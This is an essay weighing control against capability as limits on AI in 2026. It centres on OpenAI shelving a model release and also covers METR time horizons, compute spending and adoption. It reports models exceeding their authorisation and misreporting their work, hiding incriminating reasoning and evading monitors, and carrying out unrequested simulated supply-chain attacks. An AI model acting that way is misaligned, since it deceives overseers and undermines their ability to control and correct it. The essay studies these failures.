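OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and build it into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, but dropped the plan at the end of September. The model hadn't met the company's safety standards, according to a New York Times report cited in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety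 concerns*). In tests, the model sometimes carried on without asking for permission and sometimes gave users a false account of what it had done.

This is the clearest case of a lack of control holding back a model. OpenAI had already built the model and had a product and a release month in mind for it. OpenAI would presumably have released it if it had followed its instructions and described its work honestly. A more intelligent model with the same faults would have failed the same tests.

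Making the model more useful may have contributed to the faults. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard. Jain described a trade-off between safety and other goals. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also rarely gave up, even on impossible tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes similar behavior in another model, which the company had trained for long tasks. OpenAI found that persistence helped that model solve hard problems but also gave it more opportunities to do things nobody wanted. The company paused internal access to the model after seeing kinds of failure that its earlier tests had missed.

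A model that misreports its work is a worse product, because customers need accurate reports to use the work. In that sense, OpenAI was partly waiting for more capability. But asking permission doesn't help an agent finish a task, and often slows it down. A model can therefore get better at finishing tasks and worse at asking permission, which seems to have happened.

There are better reasons for caution. The account of the tests comes from OpenAI, which may have had other motives for a delay. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and had just had two embarrassing incidents. The delay was also fairly short, since thezvi was reviewing GPT-6.2 Astra in December.

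It is also hard to know whether a model that passes such tests deserves to pass. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave it very hard or impossible tasks with tempting ways to cheat by attacking nearby systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra set off about half as many alarms for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

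The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, got a very different result. It gave models a chance to carry out a simulated supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install. Nobody had asked the models to do this. According to The Next Web, a pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. OpenAI's cheating test also ran without those safeguards, so they don't explain why the two tests gave different results. Astra may have learned to avoid cheating without learning to stay within its authority in general. If so, a company could sincerely conclude that a model had met its standard when it hadn't.

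Astra was also harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. By OpenAI's own measures, control had improved in one way and weakened in another, because people had become better at directing the model but worse at finding out what it was doing.

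### Limits on what users could do

OpenAI also restricted GPT-6 Astra because of what its users might do. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the model's most advanced cybersecurity functions at first. OpenAI planned to extend access later to people defending computer systems. The ordinary version refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol.

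These limits would make sense even if Astra obeyed every instruction perfectly. Perfect obedience would make it more useful to criminals, because it wouldn't refuse them. The limits therefore concern who should be able to direct AI systems, and aren't evidence that people can't direct them.

| What OpenAI held back | Main reason | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Some reinforcement learning, in the summer | The July intrusion, and Astra's possible ability to carry out cyberattacks | The largest run restarted on 28 August |
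| Training and tool use by its most capable models, from 20 September | An agent reached the internet | Work resumed on 1 October |
| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model exceeded its authority and misreported its work | GPT-6.2 Astra was out by December |
| GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber functions | Users might misuse them | A few testers got access first |

The first row has both kinds of reason. OpenAI treats misuse and unauthorised actions by the model as two separate routes to serious harm, but some safeguards, such as software that blocks attacks, can help with both. We can't tell how long the summer pause would have lasted if OpenAI had been worried about only one of these risks.

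The restrictions on users also held back legitimate work. OpenAI expected its safeguards to interrupt some people who were doing nothing wrong, including security staff looking for flaws in their own systems. To give those people full access safely, it would have needed a reliable way to tell them from attackers. Making a model better at following instructions doesn't solve this problem, because attackers and defenders may give it the same instructions.

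### Where agents were not good enough

METR measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can do, where length is the time skilled people take. The model itself may be much faster. Its 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR's fitted curve predicts that it will succeed half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 214 minutes, but a correction in March reduced the figures for recent models by up to a fifth. In May METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

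An employer would usually want an agent to succeed more than half the time, so METR also calculates an 80% horizon, which is always shorter. The curve it fits has the form

$$\text{odds of success} = \left(\frac{H_{50}}{t}\right)^{b}$$

where $H_{50}$ is the 50% horizon, $t$ is the length of the task, and $b$ is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Suppose that $b$ is 1, so that the odds halve whenever the length doubles. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has even odds on a 16-hour task. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so its 80% horizon is 4 hours. For a success rate of 99%, the odds must be 99 to 1, and the task can be only about 10 minutes long.

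A large gap between the horizons means that an agent fails on tasks of very different lengths, including fairly short ones. The gap measures a shortage of capability, but whether that shortage stops people from using the agent depends on how easily they can spot a failure. An agent that works half the time may save a programmer hours, but even a 99% success rate may be too low for pension advice.

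In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reports that in OpenAI's own research, over half of the 4-to-8-hour tasks that agents completed successfully still needed human intervention.

This percentage doesn't show what people had to do or how long it took. They may have been explaining why an experiment had failed, which would mean the agents lacked capability, or approving a risky step, which would mean people were exercising control. If 100 tasks would each have taken a person six hours, and 55 of them needed 20 minutes of help, the staff would spend about 18 hours on work that would otherwise have taken 600.

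In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could do research without much help. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected the results in both cases. The outcome was similar when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol.

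This is good evidence of a limit on capability, because nobody was holding the agents back and experts could judge the work. More reviewers would only have rejected it sooner. A researcher who guided the agents might have got a better result, but would have been supplying the judgement that the agents lacked. The main weakness of the evidence is that it covers only two cases, neither involving Astra or the other models released that autumn.

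### Computing power and electricity

Companies kept buying computers on an enormous scale in 2026, which would have made little sense if control had been the only thing holding AI back. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment that year, 77% more than the year before. OpenAI announced in its newsletter *Pacing our model development* that it had joined a project in Ohio to build about 8 gigawatts of AI infrastructure. Epoch AI estimated that the largest AI data centre operating in September used about 0.95 gigawatts, less than an eighth of that amount.

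These plans show what companies expect computing power to be worth, but they are weak evidence that it was the main limit on the strongest systems in 2026. A data centre takes years to build, so a company that starts one now is betting on future demand. Much of the equipment will also run existing models for more customers, which does little to make the best model stronger.

Money can't remove the limit immediately, either. A data centre needs memory chips and a grid connection, and a delay in getting one can leave everything else idle. To show that such delays held back AI systems, someone would have to point to a developer that couldn't offer a finished model widely, or postponed a training run, for lack of chips or power. Such a case would make it fairly clear what more computing power would have changed. Total spending isn't enough to show this, because it would be high whether computers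 were scarce now or companies only expected them to be.

### Adoption

*Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share of American firms telling the Census Bureau they used AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. Whether Astra came out in August or September can hardly have mattered to the other 78%, since they weren't using the models already on sale.

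Large companies used AI more, but whether they gained from it is less clear. In *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the consulting firm McKinsey found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%.

The total gain in earnings from AI could have doubled while the share of companies reporting one stayed flat, because a company counts once whether AI raised its earnings by 0.1% or by 10%. Still, the flat share suggests that many companies were using agents without seeing a benefit large enough to report.

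Neither survey shows what was holding these firms back. A firm might not use AI because it can't trust agents with customers' data, which is a problem of control. It might have tried an agent that made too many mistakes, or have no staff who know how to fit agents into the business. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that kind of adjustment to take decades. Any of these constraints could slow adoption, so counting slow adoption as a separate constraint is useful only once we know its cause.

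### How well the evidence identifies a constraint

The shelved release is the strongest evidence because somebody made a definite decision and gave a reason, and we can describe fairly precisely what would have happened otherwise. The pauses are nearly as good, although OpenAI had more than one reason for the first and hasn't said how much time it lost to either. Kirgis and colleagues' experiment shows that better research judgement would have changed their verdict, but not how often this happens outside the experiment. The spending and adoption figures are much weaker evidence about causes, though they cover far more of the economy.

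Lack of control looks like the bigger limit in this comparison partly because failures of control are easier to see. Newspapers report it when a company cancels a working model because it misbehaves, but there is usually nothing to report when a company never builds a product because no model is good enough. Lack of capability could have prevented many more uses of AI in 2026 than lack of control did, and the evidence might look much the same.

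Companies also decide what the public learns about failures of control. They may hide incidents, which would make control look less scarce than it is. They may also have reasons to publicise them, since saying a model is too powerful to release advertises both the model and the company's caution. OpenAI's reports include many details that embarrassed the company, which makes them more believable, but nobody outside knows what it left out.

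There is also no common unit for comparing how far control and capability fell short. Pauses are measured in days, data centres in dollars, and time horizons by length of work. The closest thing to a price is OpenAI's estimate of what monitoring costs, but we can learn little from it about how well monitoring works. If a new model is better at hiding its reasoning, a company could spend the same amount on monitoring and find out less.

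More detailed investigations would help. In The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says that outside researchers should establish which safeguards were active during an incident, whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's remedies would deal with the causes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, while OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days.
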